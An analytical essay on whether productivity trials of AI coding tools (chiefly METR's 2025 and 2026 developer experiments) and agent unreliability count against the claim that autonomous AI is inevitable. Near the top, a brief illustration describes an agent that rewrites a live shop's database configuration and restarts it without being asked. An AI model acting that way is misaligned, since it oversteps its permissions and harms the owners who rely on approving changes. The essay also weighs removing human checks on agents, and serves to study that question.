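# Agent Unreliability and Productivity Studies as Evidence Against Inevitable AI Autonomy

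## What is the claim that autonomous AI is inevitable, and what would count against it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each next action itself. Companies now sell agents that write software, do research and answer customers. Many people in and around the industry make the stronger claim that autonomous AI is inevitable, meaning that highly autonomous agents will arrive and spread through most kinds of work whatever anyone now decides. Sceptics cite three kinds of evidence against this claim: trials in which AI tools slowed skilled workers or helped them little, the way errors accumulate over long tasks, and the slowness of companies to let agents act alone. How strongly this evidence counts against the claim depends on which part of the claim it addresses.

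### Agents, tools and autonomy

Autonomy here means the degree to which an agent's actions take effect without a person approving or checking them. Suppose a programmer looks after a web shop that has become slow. She might use an AI tool that suggests a few lines of code in her editor. She reads them, keeps or deletes them, and nothing happens to the shop until she publishes. She might instead use an agent with a lot of autonomy, which reads the error logs overnight, concludes that the database is the cause, rewrites its configuration and restarts the live shop, although nobody asked it to.

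An agent can also have very little autonomy. The overnight assistant could do the same investigation and then wait for the programmer to approve its change. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who wrote about AI risk early on, distinguished tools from agents in a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps does when it proposes a route, while an agent carries it out, as a self-driving car does.

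So an agent's autonomy depends partly on what its owner allows. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to give agents identities and treat them like human employees, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *You need to give them identities*. A company that gives its agents little autonomy may have found them unreliable, or it may just not have set up their permissions yet.

### Three strands of the claim

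The claim that autonomous AI is inevitable combines an argument about capability, one about competition and one about restraint. People who make one of these arguments often assume the other two.

The capability strand runs:

- AI systems have for years become able to do longer and harder tasks at a steady pace.
- The same kind of progress will reach the work that agents still cannot do.
- Therefore agents will become able to do most work without supervision.

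In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described AI systems that complete tasks of hours, days or weeks on their own, "in the way a smart employee would". He thought they could be one to two years away, though possibly much further, and his forecast assumed that an exponential trend would continue, which he called uncertain. Other executives have been less careful. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called agents "the new digital workforce" in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Dan Schulman, who runs the phone company Verizon, expects AGI, meaning AI at roughly human level in all areas, within 18 months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*. Tibo Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, predicts that agents will soon take most actions on the internet, as summarized in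 nextbigwhat's *OpenAI’s head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026).

These forecasts come from people who sell agents or buy a lot of them, and their wording has changed over time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that agents might that year "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. In February he imagined an agent as a junior co-worker who needs a lot of supervision. By June he was saying that agents that do "real cognitive work" had arrived, a claim much easier to satisfy than a change in company output. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI had predicted that AI would automate white-collar work within 18 months, then narrowed this to mundane tasks, as Okemwa (2026) described in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. A missed date does not refute the capability strand, but it does show that a confident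 date is weak evidence for it.

The competition strand starts where capability leaves off:

- An agent that acts is worth more to its owner than a tool that waits for a person.
- Buyers take what is worth more, and those who refuse lose ground to rivals who do not.
- Therefore, once agents are able, people will use them widely and check them less and less.

The classic statement of the claim is Gwern's 2016 essay. Its economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks. Suppose a human check takes up a share *h* of a process's time, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster. The whole process then becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*. If the check takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. The faster the AI, the more the human check limits the whole process. Gwern points to chess played by human-computer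 teams. People first chose most of the moves, later picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

But Amdahl's law covers only time. Suppose an agent errs with probability *p*, a checker catches a fraction *q* of the errors, and each uncaught error does damage valued at *C*. Dropping the check then adds *pqC* of expected damage per task, which is worthwhile only if the time saved is worth more. In high-frequency share trading, pausing for a human check is ruinous. For hospital drug orders, *C* is enormous, so the check may last a long time. Gwern allows for this. He expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse", a condition that the evidence on unreliability helps to assess. He also grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" adoption, though the pressure to adopt remains.

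Gwern's essay also argues that a system that chooses its own actions becomes more intelligent, because it can choose which data to study and what to try next. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. This is a good argument for letting AI act during training but a weaker one for autonomy in use, since a company can train a system by trial and error and still require it to ask before it changes anything in the live shop.

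People with opposing views of AI agree on the competition argument. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying a book that warns of human extinction, also explains that laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, argue that a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The supply of hardware also seems sufficient. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Their estimate is of capacity and doesn't show whether buyers have work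 for so many agents.

The restraint strand is the one that turns "likely" into "inevitable":

- When a technology brings quick, large advantages and has no close substitute, someone will build it, whoever else abstains.
- Autonomous AI is such a technology.
- Therefore bans and treaties can delay it but cannot prevent it.

Barnett and colleagues defend the inevitability claim with historical examples. Inventions tend to arrive in several places at once. Two men independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. They also cite American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within about five years. Amodei reaches a similar conclusion, though he is far more worried about the outcome. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi criticises him for calling the idea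 of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and proposing only to moderate the pace slightly.

Nuclear power, which the United States nearly stopped building, and human cloning, which nobody has pursued, are awkward cases for this strand of the argument. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power had cheap substitutes, and that cloning would take decades to yield benefits, so one generation of abstinence tells us little. Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the strand very hard to test, because almost any restriction that holds can be said to concern the wrong sort of technology or to be too recent to count. A ban that delayed a technology by thirty years would also fit the theory that restrictions "only delay" it, though such a delay would matter enormously to anyone alive now.

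Opponents mostly attack this strand. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes hard international limits on how general and capable AI may become. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, told the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate human decisions. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the ethicist Nir Eisikovits offers smartphones as a precedent, since they also seemed a fact of life before American school districts began to ban them. The precedent is modest because a school that bans phones doesn't lose business to neighboring schools, and students can still use their phones after school.

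### Which evidence bears on which strand

The inevitability claim holds only if all three strands do. Agents will not take over if they never become capable or if nobody buys them, and if governments can stop them, whether they take over is a choice.

Productivity trials and error rates bear on capability, since they measure how much AI helps skilled people and how often it fails. They also bear on competition, because a company gains no advantage over its rivals from a tool that saves no time, and because the error rate affects how much a company would lose by removing human review. Slow adoption bears on competition too, but it is poor evidence about capability, since companies can be slow to adopt technology that works well.

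These findings bear only indirectly on restraint, because measuring how long tasks take cannot show whether governments could enforce a treaty. The argument against restraint assumes that autonomous AI would bring quick, overwhelming advantages, and evidence of small gains weakens that assumption for now. Evidence of large gains would strengthen it, but would still leave open whether states could agree to forgo them.

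### How to read the studies

In a randomized trial, chance determines which workers or tasks get the AI. The two groups should therefore be similar on average in skill and difficulty, so a clear difference in results points to the AI. In the widely cited 2025 trial of experienced developers, which found a slowdown, individual tasks were randomly assigned. Surveys lack this safeguard, because people who adopt AI early may already have been faster workers.

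Even when workers are randomly assigned to use AI or not, chance affects the result, and a confidence interval shows by how much. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If a trial finds that workers were 10% faster with AI, with an interval from 5% slower to 25% faster, the result is still consistent with the AI making no difference.

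METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's researchers time people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours, or that it has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

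Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* identifies several selection effects in METR's human timings, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks left out of a study differ from those in it. METR recruited the people it timed largely through its staff's professional contacts, and had about three timings per task. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. A "five-hour" task may therefore take one hour for someone who knows the system, and the horizon overstates the agent's ability. METR also averages only successful attempts, which has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the people who gave up and probably makes hard tasks look shorter. Witkin notes that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times, because METR treated those times as fixed when it calculated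 the intervals.

His conclusion that the graph is worthless goes too far. Suppose experts reduce the time needed for long tasks much more than for short ones, so that true length grows only as the 0.7th power of measured length. A horizon that seems to double every seven months, METR's original estimate, would then double every ten months, which is still exponential growth.

### Limit or delay

Here, a limit is a barrier that more progress of the present kind will not remove, while a delay is a shortfall that present trends will close in time. The two can look identical in any single year, because in both cases agents fail, developers lose time, and managers keep final approval. The difference appears over several years.

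If there is a limit to how autonomous agents can become, we would expect their time horizons to level off, especially at high success rates. We would also expect trials repeated with newer tools to keep finding little or no gain on the same kinds of work, and companies to keep checking agents' work even after years of using them. If autonomy is only delayed, time horizons that double every seven months would grow about elevenfold in two years, slowdowns in trials would turn into speed-ups, and human checks would disappear first where mistakes do little harm.

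Slow adoption can also be explained as a delay. Gwern, in *‘tech economics’ directory*, blames inertia, because existing firms are built around human workers and have to be rethought before automation pays. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Amodei likewise accepts that some businesses will take years to adopt AI. He therefore expects the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs to take one to five years, even though he expects the technology itself sooner. The delay can also be long, and those who regard AI as a normal technology expect it to last decades.

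Trends alone may not show early on whether unreliability will only delay autonomy or limit it. METR reports no sign that the growth of time horizons is slowing, which favours delay. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at the start, so a limit could be close without yet showing in the trend. METR warns that when researchers fit a levelling-off curve to early data alone, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

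## What did the 2025 trial of experienced developers find?

The best-known evidence that AI can slow skilled workers is a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects and took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI than when they were not. Afterwards, they thought AI had made them faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to test most of the obvious objections and to see how narrow the result is.

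### How the trial worked

The participants were regular contributors to large, well-known projects, including scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The average project was about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take much more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. Defining the tasks before the coin toss made it harder for AI use to inflate the measure of output. Researchers in several earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted,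 and AI can raise both without any more work getting done, since code can become wordier and one change can be split into three.

On AI tasks, the developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They mainly ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for the subscriptions and taught each developer the basics on a half-hour call. On the other tasks, developers could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but they could still use search engines. METR paid them $150 an hour for both kinds of task.

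The developers reported the hours they had actively worked before submitting a change for review, plus any time spent on corrections the reviewer requested. Time spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. They usually recorded their screens too, which let the researchers check the self-reported times. On tasks with both measures, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings.

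### From working times to 19%

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. A plain comparison of average times makes the AI tasks 34% longer, but it is slightly unfair to the AI, because by chance the coin had given it harder tasks. The developers had forecast that the AI tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues therefore estimated the effect with a regression that takes the forecast into account:

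log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation that the forecast and AI access don't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is *e*^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives the 19% slowdown. METR (2026) later gave the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer, so the true effect in this group could be anything from barely noticeable to severe.

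Nobody whom METR asked had expected this on average:

| Who | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, and the rest were faster.

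### Where the time went

METR had people label the developers' screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. After it discarded faulty recordings, 84 hours from 74 tasks remained. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were also idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time on AI tasks, and waiting took about 4%.

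Newman (2025), who had early access to the study and put questions to its authors, concludes in *Not So Fast* that AI saved some time on research and writing code, but that developers spent more time than they saved on prompting, waiting and reviewing. He also notes that the breakdown of their time leans towards short tasks, because long recordings take more work to label, and leaves out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns. The breakdown is therefore better evidence of which activities added time than of how much they added.

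Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and wrote the solution himself.

Such a tool can slow developers down even when it often works. Suppose a task takes *m* minutes by hand. Prompting, waiting and checking take *c* minutes, the AI's result is usable with probability *r*, and if it isn't, the developer does the task by hand. The expected time with AI is then *c* + (1 − *r*)*m*, so AI saves time only if *c* is less than *rm*. On a two-hour task with a 40% chance of success, prompting, waiting and checking must take less than 48 minutes for AI to save time. With a 90% chance, the limit is 108 minutes. This is a simplification, because a developer can often repair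 a poor result, but it shows why reliability matters so much. A very reliable tool would also need less checking. In a talk later that year, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) guessed that suggestions might have to be right 95–99% of the time before developers could accept them quickly, but the trial did not measure such a threshold.

### Which explanations hold up

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They judged five likely to have contributed:

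- The developers were too optimistic about AI. They were free to ignore it, so a tool that wasted their time should have done no lasting harm, but they thought it was helping and carried on.
- They knew their projects very well, and lost more time on the kinds of task they had most experience with. If a developer already knows the solution, explaining it to an AI can take longer than typing it.
- The projects were large and complex. Developers described the AI making odd edits in unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove.
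- The AI was unreliable, as the share of rejected suggestions indicates.
- The AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, for example that a strange-looking line has to stay because older software depends on it.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models of the time. They used AI on most tasks where it was allowed and rarely cheated, with AI appearing in 3 of 54 labeled recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. An unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result, since developers who used similar editors for both kinds of task were 24% slower with AI. Abandoned tasks don't explain it either. Developers abandoned seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who abandoned none were 21% slower with AI. Other statistical methods and other measures of time also showed a slowdown. For 27 tasks that nobody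 had reviewed by the end of the trial, the researchers had to estimate the time for later corrections. When they assumed an hour for one group of tasks and none for the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

The evidence for the other ten explanations is mixed or missing. One is that the developers may have done more than the task required when they used AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and those who said that AI had enlarged their tasks lost less time than the others. Some developers also admitted that being in an experiment had led them to overuse AI. Becker and colleagues warn that all these comparisons between subgroups are only suggestive, because dividing up 246 tasks leaves few in each subgroup. The same limit applies to the five "likely" factors.

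### Objections to the result

Sixteen people is a small sample, and an interval that starts at 2% nearly includes zero. Recht (2025) argues in *Are developers finally out of a job* that the error bars mean little. METR randomized the tasks, but the developers chose what order to do them in. A developer may be tired by the fourth task in a row, or quicker with a new tool by the eighth, so the time for one task depends on the others. The regression does not account for this, and it assumes that AI changes everyone's speed by the same proportion.

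Becker and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an effect of task order, although no developer reported choosing the order according to whether AI was available. When they recalculated the interval to allow for similarities among one developer's tasks, most methods gave similar results. One method, which repeatedly redraws both the developers and their tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval, and the interval wouldn't have to widen much to include zero. The assumption of a uniform effect is a smaller problem, because random assignment still makes β roughly an average when developers differ. Recht would prefer a simple comparison of the average times in each group, but that gives a larger slowdown of 34%. His criticism is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but it gives little reason to think that AI sped these developers up. Becker said that a small study should change people's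 minds only modestly.

Many programmers complained instead that the participants had not learned to use Cursor. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about programming with AI, noted that 56% of them had never used it, and suspected that METR had mainly measured how much learning the tool slowed them down. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Becker, answered that some earlier studies had found speed-ups among developers with no more experience of their tools. Over 90% of METR's developers had reasonable experience of prompting AI models, which most people then regarded as the main skill. The outside experts also knew how experienced the developers were, and still predicted large time savings.

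The trial's data give the learning explanation little support. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks hardly changes the slowdown, and there is no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The speed-up seen in the developer experienced with Cursor also became weaker evidence after publication, when a second participant told METR that their survey answer was wrong and they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This participant had been slower with AI, and including both developers cuts the experienced group's speed-up from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, though, and Rush accepted that some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours. He added that heavy users of AI might get worse at programming without it, which would increase their measured speed-up even if AI helped them no more than before.

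The researchers agree that the code was unusually familiar to the developers and the standards unusually high, and that both limit how far the result applies. Some participants found AI very useful outside their own specialty. One who was setting up Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change to a project's history, estimated that he would have needed three more hours without it. AI might therefore greatly speed up work on small new projects and unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say they have not shown that AI fails to help most developers. They also discuss an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues in which programmers with AI were 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server from scratch.

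However, the projects' high standards helped the measurement, because a programmer couldn't appear fast by submitting half-finished work. The projects require tests, documentation and a consistent style, and another developer usually checks each change for them. Developers spent slightly longer on corrections after review when they had used AI (15 minutes against 9), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the quality of the submitted changes looked similar with and without AI.

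Hourly pay gave the developers little reason to hurry, though Becker saw no convincing sign of dawdling in the recordings. Because the pay was the same with and without AI, it could explain the slowdown only if developers dawdled more on AI tasks. They may have, since attention can wander while waiting for an AI. But salaried programmers have to wait too, so the tools would cause some of that lost time in ordinary work as well. Newman considers whether developers worked extra hard without AI in order to beat the machine. If they had, one would expect the slowdown to shrink as the novelty wore off, but it did not.

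### Belief and measurement

METR considered playing down the slowdown and giving its main chart a title about developers overestimating the benefits of AI. METR explains that it regarded the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured as more robust than the slowdown, and more likely to hold in other settings.

The trial gives stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed than that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown ends only two percentage points from zero, but the developers' own estimate of a 20% saving lies 22 points outside it. Even if AI had made no difference to their speed, they would still have been wrong by 20 points. Most of the objections above don't explain this error either. Familiar code, strict standards and lack of practice may all explain why AI didn't help, but not why people who had just done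 the work thought it had.

The developers may have judged effort instead of time. Some said that working with AI felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Their forecasts for individual tasks still correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down. So they had some idea of where AI would help most, but were wrong about whether it helped on average.

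METR still led with the slowdown. It was confident it had measured a real effect in this group, and it thought merely calling developers too optimistic would understate it. Many of its researchers also believed that AI was advancing quickly. If they were overestimating AI, playing down a result that contradicted them would have misled the public.

The size of the gap may well differ elsewhere. There were only 16 developers, and each gave their later estimate in a single survey question about all their tasks together. The 88 outside experts made the same kind of mistake, but they were all predicting the same number, so their errors aren't 88 separate confirmations. Even so, the trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool makes them faster or slower, which is a serious problem for any survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them.

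The gap weakens the inevitability claim by making testimonials about huge time savings weaker evidence that AI is capable. But companies and workers buy tools according to what they believe, and most of these developers kept using a tool that had apparently slowed them down. The competition argument could therefore hold for some time without any measurable gain, until buyers start to check for one.

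### From assistants to agents

The trial measured people working with an assistant, so its result doesn't directly apply to agents working alone. Developers would not lose some of that time if they didn't have to supervise. For example, nobody has to wait for an agent that runs overnight.

Becker gives a less obvious example, in which an AI can do task A faster than a person but can't do task B, and B requires knowing how A was done. A person who hands A to the AI has to work out what it did before starting B, and may be better off doing both tasks. An agent that could do both would avoid this extra work. So AI might keep slowing experts down until shortly before it could do the whole job without them, and a slowdown among assisted workers is weaker evidence against autonomy than it seems.

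Unreliability, by contrast, does more harm when nobody checks the results. Developers in the trial rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions and rewrote many of the others. An agent with the same tools and permission to publish its own changes would probably have done a lot of damage to these projects. This is an inference, since a rejected suggestion is not a failed task and an agent can test and revise its work before it finishes. Developers can also give an AI far more computation than Cursor users typically did, for instance by having it make many attempts and select the best.

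Using the trial as evidence about autonomy would require knowing how often an agent completes such tasks acceptably with no help, and how much harm its undetected mistakes do compared with the time it saves. METR's *Research Update* (2025) provides some direct evidence on the first question. In it, agents working alone on 18 real tasks often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood. It would also require knowing whether the unreliability lasts, which a single trial with one generation of tools can't show. The developers did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, and according to Newman, none had adopted newer agent tools such as Claude Code. Becker and colleagues thought that more reliable models could produce a speed-up even for these developers on these projects, and by February 2026 METR believed that this had probably begun to happen.

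## Do AI tools still slow experienced developers down?

AI tools probably no longer slow experienced developers down, though nobody has measured the change well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers, and this time tasks took slightly less time with AI. But many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and METR concluded that its data were unreliable. Researchers have since tried to measure AI's effect without asking anyone to give it up.

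### The second experiment

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the original trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. For each task, METR again decided at random whether the developer could use AI. More developers used agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex than in the original trial.

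| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers needed 18% less time with AI, so they worked about 1.2 times as fast. METR reports this result as a "speedup of -18%". Negative numbers in the table mean that developers took less time with AI.

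Both new intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. The evidence that something changed after early 2025 is stronger. If one treats the original sixteen developers and the ten who returned as separate samples, the difference between +19% and −18% is larger than chance would usually produce. The comparison is imperfect because six of the original developers are missing from the later group, and the ten who returned may have worked better with AI from the start.

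The new developers' results don't quite fit one explanation of the original slowdown. Becker and colleagues had thought that AI helped less on large, complex projects. If so, the new developers, whose projects were smaller and newer, should have saved more time than the returning ones. They saved less, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

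To take part, developers had to give up AI on about half their tasks. By late 2025 a growing share said they didn't want to do that, even for pay. One developer invited back from the original trial wanted to help, "but also I really like using AI!" The experiment therefore lacks the developers who expect the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had held some tasks back from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

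An invented example shows how leaving tasks out of a study can lower its estimate of AI's benefit. A developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI adds 5 minutes to eight of them and cuts the other two to 20 minutes each, so the total falls from 1,000 minutes to 880, a saving of 12%. Now suppose she keeps the two tasks that suit AI best out of the experiment. The researchers see only tasks that take 100 minutes by hand and 105 with AI, so they report a 5% slowdown even though AI makes her faster overall. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI doesn't correct this, because she removed the two tasks before the assignment. The estimate is also too low if the developers AI helps most refuse to take part.

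Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. In the original trial, developers abandoned nearly equal numbers of tasks with and without AI. If developers mostly give up on tasks that turn out to be long, the average time without AI leaves out the longest tasks, and AI again looks less useful than it is.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on interviews and surveys, it believes developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed. Because pay and tools changed together, the rise in refusals is a poor measure of how much AI had improved. Refusals also reflect what developers prefer, which may not be what makes them faster, as the original developers' loyalty to Cursor suggests. One new participant compared working without AI to walking across a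 city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could be a complaint about effort as much as time.

Running agents in parallel also makes task time hard to measure, a problem that better recruitment wouldn't solve. Suppose an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does other work, and she then spends 20 minutes checking its output. She could report 20 minutes for the task or 60. If she reports 60, the experiment counts the 40 minutes she spent on other work against the AI. Some developers told METR that this made it hard to report their time. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times being compared might not be for equivalent work.

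METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, though it adds that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more definitely that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". Because both intervals include zero, the estimates alone don't justify that wording, which depends on the argument that the missing tasks and developers are those AI helps most.

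That argument is plausible but uncertain. Developers withheld tasks because of what they expected from AI, and in early 2025 such expectations were far too high on average. The result could also be biased the other way if developers have become worse at working without AI, as Rush suggested heavy users might.

### How large the bias might be

METR published its data, so others could check whether AI helped more on the kinds of tasks that developers held back. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, pooled all the developers and estimated that AI saved them 6% of their time. An average of METR's own two estimates, weighted by precision, gives about the same figure, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

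TFD then grouped tasks by the time savings that developers had forecast before the coin toss. AI saved 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. In a model with a separate effect for each developer, AI saved 7% on average and 25% for the developer it helped most.

To estimate how much selection might be lowering the measured saving, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The estimated saving then rises to 20%. TFD deliberately favoured high values and does not present this as a best guess. The analysis has no margins of error, and TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because higher thresholds seemed to give larger differences. The developer with the largest gain was probably also lucky, although the model partly corrects for this by pulling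 extreme estimates towards the average.

Even so, the figure could be higher than 20%, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. If the developer who spoke of 2 hours instead of 20 was right, AI would have saved 90% of the time on those tasks. The reanalysis makes METR's explanation more credible, since AI does seem to have helped more where developers expected it to, but it cannot show how much more AI would have helped on tasks that nobody submitted.

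### Estimates without a control group

In a controlled trial of AI tools, the tasks people do without AI become more expensive as AI improves, because researchers have to pay for the extra hours. These tasks are the control group. In May 2026, METR noted that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own two, dated from 2024 or earlier. Newer estimates mostly rely on someone's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI, instead of a control group.

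For a study that METR (2026) published in February, Amy Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven members of METR's technical staff in January 2026. The AI model GPT-5 read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work. Deng told it to ignore failed work and anything that existed only because of the AI, such as setting up agents. Deng estimated the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Dividing GPT-5's estimates by the time spent gave savings factors from about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person.

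Deng treats these factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff had become, for several good reasons:

- When Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by people, GPT-5 usually gave the longer time.
- People use Claude Code where they expect it to do well, so the transcripts leave out the tasks on which it would have been useless.
- They also use it for things they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.
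- Coding is only part of the job. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then sits in meetings for four gets through 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

Deng's method may also miss some of the human work. If a person reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing a message, none of that time counts, although the 2025 recordings showed developers spending time checking AI output.

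The person with the highest savings factor ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Seven people are too few to show that running agents in parallel caused the higher savings. But METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they could have missed a real benefit of working this way.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, taken between February and April 2026, relied on the workers' own guesses. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The difference makes sense if AI makes unimportant work faster. For example, a researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but hardly matters to the project. In another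 piece from May, METR therefore separates the gain on tasks people would have done anyway, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown.

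The developers in that trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported threefold speed-up to twofold and eliminate a reported 1.4-fold gain in value. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge their speed with AI by that much, or whether they misjudge value as badly.

Estimates based on output have similar weaknesses. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and in METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that its researchers are therefore plausibly more than twice as productive. The model that METR (2026) published with this argument divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else:

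*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

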